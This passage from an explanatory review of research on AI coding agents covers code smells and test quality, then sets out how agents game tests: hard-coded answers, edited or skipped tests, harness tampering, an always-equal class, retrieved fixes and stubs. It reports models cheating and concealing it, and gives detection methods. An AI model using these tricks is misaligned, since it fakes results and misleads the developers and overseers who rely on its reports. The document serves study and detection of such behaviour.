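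Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository. The rate was almost the same for issues more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%), so developers may tend to fix such problems early or not at all. In a hand-checked sample, about 86% of the warnings were real problems, and about 85% of the labels for whether an issue had survived were correct. An issue also counted as gone if somebody had deleted or rewritten the whole file.

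The study has no human comparison group, so the 22.7% can't show whether smells last longer in agent-written code than in human-written code. Liu and colleagues left out a human group because it would have included untraced AI-written code. They note that earlier research found long-lived smells in human code too.

Cynthia and colleagues looked at changes that had already passed review. They compared the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents from 206 Python repositories in the AIDev dataset. SonarQube found at least one new issue in 190 of the fixes (16%). As in the larger study, about 89% of the issues were smells, including 212 repeated pieces of text, 157 over-complex functions and 114 unused parameters. Only 48 were bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most severe category. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which stops a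 Python program as soon as that line runs.

The two studies give quite different impressions of the individual agents.

| Agent | Commits with a new issue (Liu and colleagues) | New issues per commit | Merged fixes with a new issue (Cynthia and colleagues) | New issues per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 7.5% | 1.30 | 20.8% of 106 | 2.2 |
| Claude | 11.5% | 1.95 | 53.3% of 15 | 4.6 |
| Cursor | 10.9% | 1.59 | 22.5% of 40 | 8.3 |
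| Devin | 9.4% | 0.89 | 26.0% of 100 | 1.0 |
| Gemini | 14.8% | 1.39 | Not included | Not included |
| Codex | Not included | Not included | 13.2% of 949 | 0.5 |

A few very large changes distort the averages for merged fixes. One Cursor pull request accounts for 233 of Cursor's 331 issues, and one Copilot pull request accounts for 94 of Copilot's 235. When Cynthia and colleagues compared issue densities instead, they found no statistically significant difference between the agents, though Cursor's median remained higher. The comparison included only 15 fixes by Claude Code and 40 by Cursor, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Still, these results give a team no good reason to choose an agent by its raw number of smells. This study has no human comparison group either.

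Build code shows a similar mixture of harm and repair. These files tell a computer how to compile and package a program and which outside libraries it needs. Ghammam and Almukhtar (2026), in *AI builds, We Analyze*, examined 945 build files from 387 agents' pull requests, again without human changes for comparison. Most of the files (824) had no smells before or after the change. Agents added smells to 66 files and removed them from 31. The most common new smell was a wildcard in place of a library's version number:

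```text
implementation "com.example:parser:+"
```

The plus sign selects the newest version, so a program that builds today could fail to build later. Other frequent smells were missing error handling and libraries that their makers no longer recommend. Ghammam and Almukhtar attributed about 65% of smell removals to deliberate improvements. In one case, Copilot moved passwords and web addresses out of a build file and into settings. Projects merged 61.4% of the pull requests, usually without further human edits.

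### Agents' code compared with people's

The best-known evidence that agents duplicate more code than people do comes from Huang and colleagues, who calculated redundancy scores for 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python project for building AI agents. Agents' pull requests averaged 0.2867, which is 1.87 times the average of 0.1532 for people's pull requests.

These numbers measure resemblance, so they don't mean that 29% of agents' code was duplicated or that agents made 1.87 times as many copies. The score also depends on how many functions a pull request adds, because each new function is another chance to find a close match. Huang and colleagues didn't adjust for that. They limited the comparison to one repository because of the computation required, and they warn that the result might not generalise. They believe that agents mostly produce Type-4 clones while people copy and paste, but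 they didn't sort the clones by type to check.

Across 3,858 pull requests in a wider set of Python projects, the same researchers found little difference between agents and people on older measures. Agents added about 24 lines on average and people about 23. Of more than 22,000 file changes, only five by agents and six by people had high cyclomatic complexity (10 or more). In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, SonarQube's measure of duplicated lines was also below 3% for every agent, but it detects matching text and would miss a loop like B's.

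Huang and colleagues then used a language model to classify each human reviewer's comment in the wider set as neutral or as one of six emotions. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's pull requests, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers conclude that reviewers miss redundancy in code when the code looks plausible.

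This is weak evidence for that conclusion. The study measured redundancy in one project and emotions across many, and didn't test whether reviewers responded differently to redundant pull requests. Reviewers may also be less likely to show anger at an agent than at a colleague who ignored advice. The emotion classifier was trained on general English and may misread technical discussion. The comments show that reviewers rarely complained in emotional terms about agents' pull requests, but reviewers could still object to redundant code calmly, for example by asking the agent to reuse a helper.

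Other comparisons use models' solutions to short, standalone exercises. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found significantly more smells per solution in models' code than in human code. Zhu and colleagues cite an opposite result from Santa Molison and colleagues, who used SonarQube and found fewer issues in models' solutions than in people's. Zhu and colleagues suspect that SonarQube's total combined trivial layout issues, which models handle well, with deeper design problems.

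Their own experiment gave 90 programming-contest problems to five models and compared each answer with a correct human submission. The largest model, Qwen3-Coder 480B, wrote 11 overlong functions, compared with one in the human set. Llama 3.3 wrote none, and only the human set contained class-wide variables that few of the class's functions used. Models had one attempt at each problem, and the larger ones wrote many of their longest functions in failed attempts at hard problems. The results could therefore partly reflect code that no agent with access to tests would submit.

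Zhu and colleagues had MetaGPT build five applications, each from four increasingly demanding specifications. Larger programs tended to have more architectural smells, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the number of smells and the number of lines (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). This does not establish their proposed law that quality collapses as code volume grows, because they used total counts, and a larger program has more places for a smell to occur. Evidence of decay would be a rise in smells per thousand lines, or a faster rise than in human-written programs of the same size, but they had no human-built applications to compare.

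They also conclude that detailed prompts don't help. The more detailed specifications mostly added features, such as coins and levels in a game, rather than design requirements. In the contest experiment, a longer prompt with a template didn't reduce overlong functions either, but Zhu and colleagues point out that the prompt set no limit on function length. *A Causal Perspective on Measuring, Explaining and Mitigating Smells in LLM-Generated Code* reports that prompt design is decisive in how likely a model is to write smells. A specific rule, such as "reuse existing parsers", may well help where a general request for quality doesn't.

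*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, describes a study by He and colleagues that compared how GitHub projects changed after adopting Cursor with how similar projects changed over the same period. Development sped up greatly for a while, but static analysis warnings and code complexity rose and stayed higher. The comparison rules out many ordinary explanations, such as a general increase in warnings across GitHub, but it can't separate the effect of agents from that of Cursor's other features or show which changes caused warnings and complexity to rise.

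*GenAI's Hidden Cost* (Niemeyer and Wessel, 2026) tracked 1,091 Python projects before and after the arrival of generative AI and found that the effect depends on project size. Problems in the code itself accumulated faster in small and medium projects but not in large ones. In large projects, architectural problems fell faster than before, while design problems increased. MetaGPT's trouble with architecture may therefore have more to do with building a program from scratch than with working on an established one.

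### Smells in agents' tests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of tests in agent-assisted and human pull requests. It covers 114,134 pull requests merged into 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents took part in 18,375 of them, and the rest form the human comparison group. The study compares the two groups within each repository and accounts for the size of the change.

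Across all the projects, about 60% of pull requests changed test code, whether or not an agent took part. Within the same repository, however, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high if an agent had taken part. In a repository where 60% of human pull requests change tests, about 71% of those with agents would. This difference doesn't appear in the overall figures because agents' share of the work varies between projects.

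Pull requests with agents added tests more often than people's did, and changed or deleted existing tests less often. This matters for smells because changing an existing test requires knowing what it was meant to check, while a new test can stand on its own. Compared with people's pull requests, those with agents were associated with a smaller increase in smells when they added tests and a larger increase when they changed existing ones. Both results were borderline, and neither appeared when Milanese and colleagues looked at individual tests. Their earlier study of AIDev found only negligible differences in test smells.

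Changing tests might be harder for agents, possibly because they react to test failures and an outdated test can still pass. In a benchmark that Milanese and colleagues cite, Shang and colleagues found that agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour.

Other measures also don't show that agents write worse tests overall. Tests added with agents were more likely to check whether the code's behavior was correct. In the 95 repositories that the researchers could build, the tests covered changed production code about equally well in both groups. The exception was pull requests that contained only tests, where tests written with agents covered 11.1 percentage points less of the code they exercised, though that figure comes from only 11 repositories.

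### Running patch B through the checks

A static analyser takes the least effort to use while the agent is still working. *Silent Technical Debt in AI-Generated Code*, a practitioner's guide to Codex, shows how to run the analyser Ruff each time the agent writes a file. If Ruff finds a problem, the agent gets the warning and can fix the problem before anyone reviews the change. One of the guide's rules would catch the `except:` in ArchiveBox. But the rule only applies when no exception type is named, so an agent could satisfy it by writing `except Exception:` and still hide almost all the same errors.

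Patch B would pass these rules. The function uses every variable, including `strict`, which it reads in its first line. Its cyclomatic complexity is 4, because it has two conditions and one loop. The analyser misses both of B's smells because they depend on code outside the function. A coverage tool, which records the lines that tests run, would show that no test enters the `strict` branch, but a developer would still have to find out whether any part of the program uses that branch.

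A clone detector compares new code with existing code. The guide to Codex recommends jscpd, which looks for duplicated blocks, and sets it to ignore blocks under five lines. If the agent had pasted the body of `split_units` into B, jscpd could have found the copy by searching both files. But the guide's command runs it only on the file the agent has just edited, so it would miss a helper stored elsewhere. Even if it searched the whole repository, it would probably miss B's loop if `split_units` did the same job with a search pattern.

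Comparing embeddings is more likely to catch B, because it doesn't depend on matching text. But B also converts each part to seconds and adds the results, so it would only partly resemble `split_units`. Somebody has to set the similarity threshold for a warning, and one low enough to catch B would also flag many pairs of functions that merely resemble each other.

A language-model reviewer that can search the repository could find the helper by searching for what it does, and the dead branch by listing the callers of `parse_duration`. A reviewer that sees only the diff could still question why the agent added an option nobody requested.

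*Beyond Strict Rules* (2026) tested four models on code smells and found that they could identify some reliably. Results varied between models for "feature envy", where a function relies more on another class's data than on its own. All four struggled with "shotgun surgery", where one change to a program requires edits in many places. B would create a small case of shotgun surgery, because supporting days would require edits to both the helper and B's own table.

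Even a reviewer that finds the duplication may not mention it under the rule against low-value comments, because B works. Teams can set a different rule. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues describe a system at Ericsson in which four agents each review one aspect of quality. Developers there rated 96% of 206 findings as correct, and 69% of the correct ones as important enough to fix. So comments about quality needn't be a nuisance, at least when the developers have agreed to receive them.

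### Code health and the cost of review

In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers asked whether poor code also makes automated review more expensive. They measured code quality with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene calculates from smells such as deep nesting and duplicated logic. They measured cost in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes and that its provider charges for.

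They took 465 agents' pull requests from 246 repositories and ran the same process on each with three different language models. Four agents reviewed the change, and a fifth fixed the problems they reported. For each language model, the researchers then fitted an equation of this form:

```text
log(tokens) = constant + b × CodeHealth + c × log(lines changed)
              + effect of the language + effect of the repository
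```

For all three models, b was negative, which means that healthier code took fewer tokens to review and fix when the number of changed lines stayed the same. Each extra point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, or roughly 22% to 35% fewer over the 6.9 points between a typical unhealthy pull request (2.8) and a typical healthy one (9.7). Most of the difference came from the review, where agents took more steps to read unhealthy code but didn't write more comments about it.

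File size may explain most of this. Unhealthy files tend to be long, so an agent that opens one has more to read even if the pull request changes only a few lines. When the researchers also adjusted for file size, the link between CodeHealth and cost disappeared. They interpret this to mean that poor code raises the cost through file size, but it could also mean that CodeHealth is partly a measure of length. Either way, a team that wants cheaper reviews has more reason to split up large files than to raise the score in other ways, though the study was observational, so the saving isn't guaranteed.

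Borg works at CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric. The team published its main hypothesis and analysis plan in advance, which left less room to pick favourable results, although the review agents had already started running by then. The study didn't compare agents' code with people's. In a separate controlled experiment, Borg and colleagues had developers extend code written with or without AI help, and found no significant difference in the CodeHealth of the resulting code.

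In the final step of the review process, the fifth agent applied all the review comments to a pull request in one pass. This did little to improve maintainability, as the median CodeHealth did not change.

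## How agents game tests and checks

Code smells make working code harder to maintain, but a gamed patch, such as patch C with its table of expected answers, may not work at all outside its tests. Agents learn to write patches like this partly because developers reward them during training for code that passes tests.

### Why training on tests encourages gaming

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to high scores. For coding agents, the score usually comes from tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes software that builds such tasks from merged GitHub pull requests. The software separates each fix from the tests that came with it and restores the repository to its state before the fix. The agent must then write its own fix, and it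 earns a reward only if the tests pass.

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, give the arithmetic for a small coding agent that they trained at Microsoft Research. The agent attempts each task eight times, and training compares the eight results:

```text
score = (reward for this attempt − mean reward of the eight attempts)
        / standard deviation of the eight rewards
```

Training makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt's score is positive, and less likely if it is negative. Suppose an agent attempts `parse_duration` eight times and the reward depends only on the three visible tests. Six attempts fail, and the two that pass produce patches A and C. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A and C both score (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure scores about −0.6. Training therefore reinforces the steps that led to C,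 such as opening the test file and copying the answers, as strongly as the steps that led to A.

Other parts of the reward can even favour C, which copies the answers. Kim and colleagues reduce the reward for successful attempts that run past a set length, because long attempts are expensive. A rule like this would give C the higher reward if copying the answers takes fewer steps than finding the helper. Their own agent had little chance to gain this way, because they hid the tests that decided whether a fix worked.

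The Qwen team argues that reward hacking is inevitable when training keeps optimizing for an imperfect measure. In one of its training runs, which had no penalty for shortcuts, a growing share of the passes relied on them, and the rate of passes without shortcuts fell sharply late in training. By the end, a monitor flagged shortcuts in 37.8% of the model's runs, averaged over three benchmarks.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, attempts at hacking stayed at or below about 3% over successive rounds of training, while the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, rose from 49.1% to 61.5%. Hacking probably stayed rare because it earned no reward. The grader used hidden tests and replaced any of those test files that the agent had edited. But the model was small, and *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for measuring test gaming,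 found that stronger models generally cheat more, so the result may not hold for the largest agents.

### Weak tests and active exploitation

A wrong patch can pass because the tests are weak. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents audit patches that had already passed coding benchmarks. One task was to make Navidrome, a music server, record the image files belonging to each album, which required a new database column. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, added the matching field in the code but never created the column, so Navidrome had nowhere to store the file names. The patch passed because the only graded test checked whether a folder scan found `cover.jpg`. Nothing in the patch suggests that the model exploited this gap, and it may just have left out the column by mistake.

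In another patch from the same audit, the agent actively exploited a test that required one piece of compressed data to be smaller than another. The agent's code met the size requirement by cutting the end off the data, which left a file that no program could decompress. A comment in the code reads "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible".

The Qwen team makes the same distinction between false successes that arise passively, from gaps in the tests, and those that an agent actively causes. The remedies overlap, since a better test would have caught both patches. But a stronger test suite won't stop an agent from editing the tests or downloading the answer.

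Tests can also contain errors that encourage gaming. The Qwen team found a task with a five-word description about deleting a dataset, and its test required a misspelled output message. An agent that wrote correct code and spelled the message properly would fail, while one that had somehow learned of the misspelling would be rewarded.

### The main forms of gaming

Special-casing means writing code that recognises the tested inputs. Patch C does this openly, but a special case can also look like a sensible condition. Kim and colleagues give an example from SymPy, a mathematics library, in which an agent had to repair a calculation on matrices:

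```python
if has_symbol and self.rows >= 5:
    return self._eval_det_lu()
```

The example in the bug report began to fail at exactly five rows, so the patch sends matrices of that size to a different method and leaves the faulty method in place. An agent can also wrap the code in a broad exception handler that hides the reported error. Broad exception handling is a common smell in agents' code, but Kim and colleagues count it as a hack when it suppresses the failure the agent was supposed to fix.

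Agents can also change the tests or their expected outputs. They may delete an assertion, mark a failing test to be skipped, or replace a stored result with whatever the new code produces. If `parse_duration("1h30m")` wrongly returned 90, for example, an agent could change the test to expect 90. Agents often have good reasons to edit tests, because a change in behaviour usually requires new expected outputs. Kim and colleagues therefore ask whether the correct fix would also pass the edited test. If it would, the agent has only updated the test.

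Altering the test harness, the software that finds the tests, runs them and records the results, can make wrong code pass without any edit to a test. An agent might change the settings so that the harness never collects a failing test, or end the program early with a code that signals success. Yao and colleagues also look for code that interferes with comparisons, as in this version of `parse_duration`:

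```python
class Seconds(int):
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def parse_duration(text):
    return Seconds(0)
```

Every result compares as equal to whatever the test checks it against, so all three visible tests pass. Other code checks whether a test is running, for example by looking for a variable that the test tool pytest sets, and behaves differently when one is.

Agents can similarly weaken CI by skipping checks, ignoring their results, relaxing linter rules, raising a time limit, or having a failing test retried until it passes. A special case in `parse_duration` affects one function, but a weaker CI check applies to every later change until somebody restores it. The Qwen team groups these CI edits with harness tampering.

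An agent may instead retrieve an existing fix. Training and benchmark tasks often come from old pull requests, so the answer may already be online. In one of the Qwen team's examples, the agent identified the pull request that had fixed the issue in a Cloudflare project and requested its diff. In another, it searched GitHub for the title of an issue. An agent can also search the repository's history, which sometimes contains commits made after the task's starting point.

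Retrieving an existing fix is cheating in training and evaluation because the score is meant to measure what the agent can work out. The retrieved code may still be good, and a developer who found an existing fix would normally use it if the licence allowed. A reviewer who sees only the diff cannot tell that the agent retrieved the fix.

Stubs make an unfinished feature look finished. If an issue asked for `parse_duration` and `format_duration`, but the tests called only the first, an agent could leave the second as a function that does nothing. Yao and colleagues look for stubs by listing every function, option and behaviour in the request and checking that each exists and works.

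*Building to the Test* (2026) describes a more elaborate form of test gaming by agents asked to build a software library, which is code for other programs to use. When the agents could run the tests while working, they wrote the tested behaviour directly into a throwaway demo, and either left out the library or never used it in the demo. When they couldn't run the tests, they didn't do this, but they built too little of the library.

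Agents also write tests of their own, and some of these cannot fail. Kim and colleagues found this assertion in a change to scikit-learn, a machine-learning library:

```python
assert np.logical_or(thresholds <= 1, thresholds >= 0).all()
```

One agent-written test was meant to check that every threshold lies between 0 and 1. Its assertion always holds because it only requires each threshold to be at least 0 or at most 1, which is true of every number. The agent needed `logical_and` to require both. A test like this rarely changes a benchmark score, because the grader uses its own tests, but it can mislead a reviewer who takes a new passing test as evidence that the code works. The error may also be an honest mistake.

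### Where the taxonomies disagree

The three groups built their lists for different purposes. The Qwen team wanted to know which behaviours to discourage in training, so it lists ways an agent might pass without doing the work. Kim and colleagues wanted to count hacks in finished runs. Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether a passing patch met its requirements.

| Behaviour | Qwen team | Kim and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
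|---|---|---|---|
| Code specialised to the tested inputs | Listed | A hack if it steers the reported example around the fault | A hack if confirmed as deliberate, otherwise "overfit" |
| Weakening a test that the grader will replace | Listed | A hack, but an ineffective one | A serious warning sign |
| Searching the repository's history | Listed if the agent is trying to reconstruct the fix | A hack if the agent is after the hidden fix or tests | No specific check |
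| A stub behind a working entry point | Not listed | Not listed | Has its own check |
| A new test that cannot fail | Not listed | Recorded, but not enough for a verdict of hacking | Part of the general quality review |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | Listed | Not listed | Supporting evidence only |

The largest disagreement is over failed attempts. Kim and colleagues record separately whether a behaviour was present and whether it was effective, meaning it could plausibly have changed the score. If an agent weakens a test that the grader later replaces, they count the behaviour as present but ineffective. Yao and colleagues audit only patches that passed, so they would exclude an agent that tried to cheat and failed. Failed attempts are still useful to a team choosing an agent, because an ordinary project may not replace edited tests before running them.

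They also treat the repository's history differently. Kim and colleagues allow an agent to read old commits to find out when a bug appeared, which is normal debugging. They count it as a hack when the agent finds a commit from after the start of the task, copies the fix, or looks for the hidden tests. The Qwen team's definition also refers to reconstructing a future fix, but one of its examples is an agent that only searched the history for a pull request's number.

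### How common it is

The Qwen team had an automated reviewer examine a Qwen model's runs on its training tasks. Across all runs, 59.99% passed. The team reports the following results for each behaviour:

| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate | Difference from all runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting code to the visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% | −8.37 |
| Searching the repository's history for a fix | 21.11% | 56.55% | −3.44 |
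| Patching with the grader in mind | 8.78% | 56.39% | −3.60 |
| Tampering with the test harness | 8.25% | 41.47% | −18.52 |
| Looking up a fix in outside sources | 7.03% | 61.69% | +1.70 |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.32% | 72.34% | +12.35 |
| Changing tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% | −12.70 |

Only retrieving someone else's solution worked. Code fitted to the visible tests can still fail on tests that the agent has not seen, and editing a test doesn't help if the grader runs its own copy. A retrieved solution, however, is the fix that the tests were written for. The team had removed later commits from the repositories, so there was little to find in the history. They had also disabled network access, but only for tasks that didn't need it.

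These differences in pass rate do not measure how much each behaviour helped or hurt. An agent may start editing tests after several honest attempts have failed, so the low pass rate may partly reflect a hard task. More than a quarter of the runs that used retrieval failed. A behaviour with a below-average pass rate can still earn rewards, since more than half the runs that fitted code to the visible tests passed.

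The 30% figure also counts every run with a suspicious behaviour, whether or not that behaviour decided the result, so it is not a rate of confirmed cheating. Checking each case can lower such a figure considerably. Kim and colleagues used simple rules to flag 546 of their agent's 2,499 runs on SWE-bench Verified (22%) as possible hacks. Language models then judged each case and confirmed 31, or 1.2% of all runs. Elsewhere the same paper gives the rate of attempts as 2.5% and as 3.07%. It also reports that no hack succeeded, yet its worked example is a "confirmed effective" hack. The safest reading is that the agent attempted hacks in a few percent of runs or less, and succeeded in even fewer.

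Yao and colleagues found that 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches broke a requirement of their task. This figure includes honest omissions, such as Navidrome's missing column, so it doesn't measure gaming alone.

*ImpossibleBench* avoids much of this uncertainty by making honest success impossible. It changes a coding task's tests so that they contradict the written request. For `parse_duration`, the request might still define "1h30m" as 5400 seconds while the test checks for 5401. An honest agent would write correct code, fail the test and report the conflict. An agent can pass only by following the test instead of the request, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. *ImpossibleBench* reports that leading models cheated frequently.

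The method measures what agents do under unusual pressure, since ordinary tasks can be solved honestly. It also assumes that the request should take priority over the tests. In a real project, a test may be more up to date than the description, and an agent that followed the test might be acting sensibly, as long as it reported the conflict.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues used the same kind of task to study Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model. Of their 103 transcripts, 42 contained a successful hack. In others, the model considered a workaround and rejected it, or accepted that the tests would fail. They took the transcripts from an existing dataset to study hacking, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often the model hacks in general.

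### When cheating distorts a measurement

METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. METR uses the test to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

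The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that Sol exploited faults in the test environment, obtained solutions it wasn't meant to see, and then tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation for the model, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

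An example shows how the estimate can move so far. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, passes four by cheating and fails two. Counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40% and a horizon shorter than 16 hours, while counting it as success gives a rate of 80% and a horizon longer than 16 hours. METR's tasks take at most about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours extrapolates far beyond any task the model attempted.

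Neither number is a good estimate of Sol's ability, and METR considers none of the figures reliable. Counting cheating as failure may understate Sol's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. The comparison with other models is also limited, because METR can only count the cheating it detects. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw reasoning, which may have made Sol's cheating easier to see. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post before publication.

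### Hack, shortcut or misreading

Some of these cases leave little doubt about what the agent was doing, but a hard-coded value alone can have several explanations. The constants 3600 and 60 in patch A are standard time conversions. A constant is also legitimate if the request specifies it, such as the exact text of an error message. The constants in patch C are suspicious because they match the tests and leave the function useless for anything else.

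Yao and colleagues describe a harder case from Open Library, an online book catalogue. Users can attach notes to books, and the task involved moving notes from one catalogue entry to another. If the new entry already held a conflicting note, the program had to keep both notes and report how many it had failed to move. The official test contained one conflict, so the correct count was 1. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that cancelled the whole move when there was a conflict and always reported 1.

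This could be a hack, in which the agent returned the number that would pass, or a shortcut, in which it handled the simplest case and stopped. It could also be a misreading, because the request described its example as "one failure" and said that notes must remain unchanged in a conflict. An agent could reasonably have taken this to mean that any conflict should cancel the whole move and a cancelled move counts as one failure.

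Yao and colleagues label the patch a case of reward hacking but say they make no claim about the model's intent. Their stronger evidence comes from tests that don't depend on the constant. Notes without a conflict should still have moved but didn't, and another function that the patch left alone still deleted conflicting notes. They instruct the auditing agents to "label mechanisms, not motives" unless the coding agent stated its motive, and to choose the milder verdict, an incomplete patch, when the evidence is unclear.

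Misreadings are common enough to justify this caution. Kim and colleagues found that in one failure, their agent had read "-1 hour 30 minutes" as −60 + 30 minutes, giving −30 instead of −90. If the tests had contained only positive durations, the incorrect patch would have passed, even though the agent hadn't tried to game anything. They also found that the agent took shortcuts late in some long runs, submitting a patch it had acknowledged was incomplete, often because it judged the task too hard. Submitting unfinished work is honest if the agent says so in its final message, but claiming success misleads the reader even if the agent never touched a test.

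The trajectory can help separate these cases, but reviewers need to read an agent's written reasoning carefully. Meek and colleagues had to remove examples from their data because the model had only discussed a hack and, in some cases, then rejected it. The Qwen team lists a case in which an agent, while deciding whether to restore a test file, wondered whether the grader might have replaced the tests. The agent was thinking about the grader, but it was also trying to work out what its instructions required.

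An agent's motive usually matters less than its behaviour to a reviewer deciding whether to merge a change. The Open Library patch, for example, needs the same repair in all three cases. Motive matters more to the developers who train the model, because they would address a misreading by writing clearer tasks and a deliberate hack by changing the rewards. Signs of concealment, such as Sol's attempts to hide what it had done, also give a team reason to doubt the agent's other reports.

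### Consequences beyond the code

Gaming that goes unnoticed in training may affect how a model behaves elsewhere. Meek and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic as evidence that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions in other situations too. In their own experiments, Meek and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity that accompanied hacking in code, and suppressing it also reduced hacking in tasks that involved no code. This supports only part of the larger claim, because the result comes from one model and concerns only other forms of reward hacking.

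The harm can also reach outsiders. Meek and colleagues mention a recent incident in which a swarm of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Citing a 2026 report by METR, they blame it largely on misconfigured training environments, which the agents hacked to increase their reward. Agents pursuing reward in the same way inside a repository might only have edited a settings file.

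## How gamed patches are detected

A short script can find hacks that leave obvious traces, such as a deleted test or a changed settings file. Reviewers can find others only by running the code on new inputs or reading through the agent's steps. Every method misses some hacks, so a team needs several, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least effort.

### Edits to tests and CI settings

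The simplest detector takes the diff and flags changes to tests, coverage thresholds (the minimum share of the code that tests must run) and CI settings. GitHub gives human reviewers four questions for this step:

- Did coverage thresholds change?
- Did the agent remove, rename or skip any tests?
- Did the CI checks stop running on pull requests or on forks (other people's copies of the project)?
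- Do any CI steps now run only under conditions that didn't apply before?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, GitHub wants an explicit justification before the review continues. A script can check the first two by comparing the thresholds and the list of tests before and after the change. The last two are harder to automate because there are many ways to write a condition that skips a step.

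This check misses patch C, which changes no tests. Flagging every test edit would also flag many legitimate changes, since about 60% of the pull requests that Milanese and colleagues studied changed test code. Flagging only removed assertions, skipped tests and lower thresholds would produce far fewer false alarms.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared edit detection with held-out tests and LLM judges. Agents tried to solve 154 hard programming-contest problems, each in a folder with a test script and a file of test cases that the agent could open and edit. The main runs used Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro, all models from 2025. A person then reviewed the submissions that any detector had flagged, which covered 27 problems.

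Only Gemini changed the test files. It deleted the test script five or six times (the paper gives both numbers) and edited it once. Its solutions were correct in all of these cases. Gabor and colleagues suspect that Gemini's training taught it to clean up after itself, so they don't count the deletions as hacks, but they do count the edit because it removed a time limit. Edit detection therefore found one hack and missed every hard-coded answer.

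### Running the original tests

A project can restore the tests and test settings from before the agent's change and run them on the new code. This undoes any weakening of the tests, so nobody has to decide whether an edit was honest. Some restored tests may fail on a correct patch, because they expect the old behaviour and the issue asks for something different.

Running all the original tests helps detect gamed patches. The benchmark didn't run Navidrome's existing storage tests, which fail on the agent's patch with a "no such column" error and would have exposed the missing database column.

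Restoring the tests doesn't help if the agent's code interferes with the test tool while it runs. To catch this, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues wrote a stricter checker that doesn't use pytest (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026). It loads the solution in a separate process, calls the function directly, converts the result to text and compares the text with the expected answer. The `Seconds(0)` object, whose equality check always returns true, would become "0" and fail to match "5400". A solution that ends the program early returns nothing, so it fails too. Settings files that rewrite pytest's reports have no effect, because the checker never loads them.

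Hu and colleagues used both checkers to define a confirmed hack:

```text
confirmed hack = the code contains one of three known tricks
                 and passes under pytest
                 and fails the strict check
```

The combination avoids flagging a trick that had no effect, or a solution that failed the strict check for an unrelated reason. The researchers inspected 400 submissions with this label by hand, and all were hacks. They didn't inspect unlabelled submissions in the same way, so the result doesn't show how many hacks the definition misses. It does miss hard-coded answers, because the strict checker uses the same inputs as the original tests. Patch C would therefore pass. Hard-coding explains most of the strict passes by two of the models that Hu and colleagues trained.

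### Constants shared with the tests

Another cheap script can collect the constants that a patch adds and compare them with the constants in the tests. For `parse_duration`, the expected outputs are 45, 120 and 5400:

| Patch | Numbers in the code | Shared with the expected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3600, 60, 1 | None |
| C | 45, 120, 5400 | 45, 120, 5400 |

Patch C also contains all three input strings, which makes a coincidence very unlikely. But an agent could avoid this check by writing 5400 as `54 * 100`, or by having the code read the answers from the test file when it runs.

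The comparison can also flag legitimate code. If the project had a fourth test checking that "1m" gives 60, the script would flag patch A for containing 60, even though A is correct. The script could ignore common numbers, but it would then miss some real hacks. It would have to check for 1 to catch the Open Library patch, which always reported exactly 1 failed move, but that check would also flag a large share of ordinary code.

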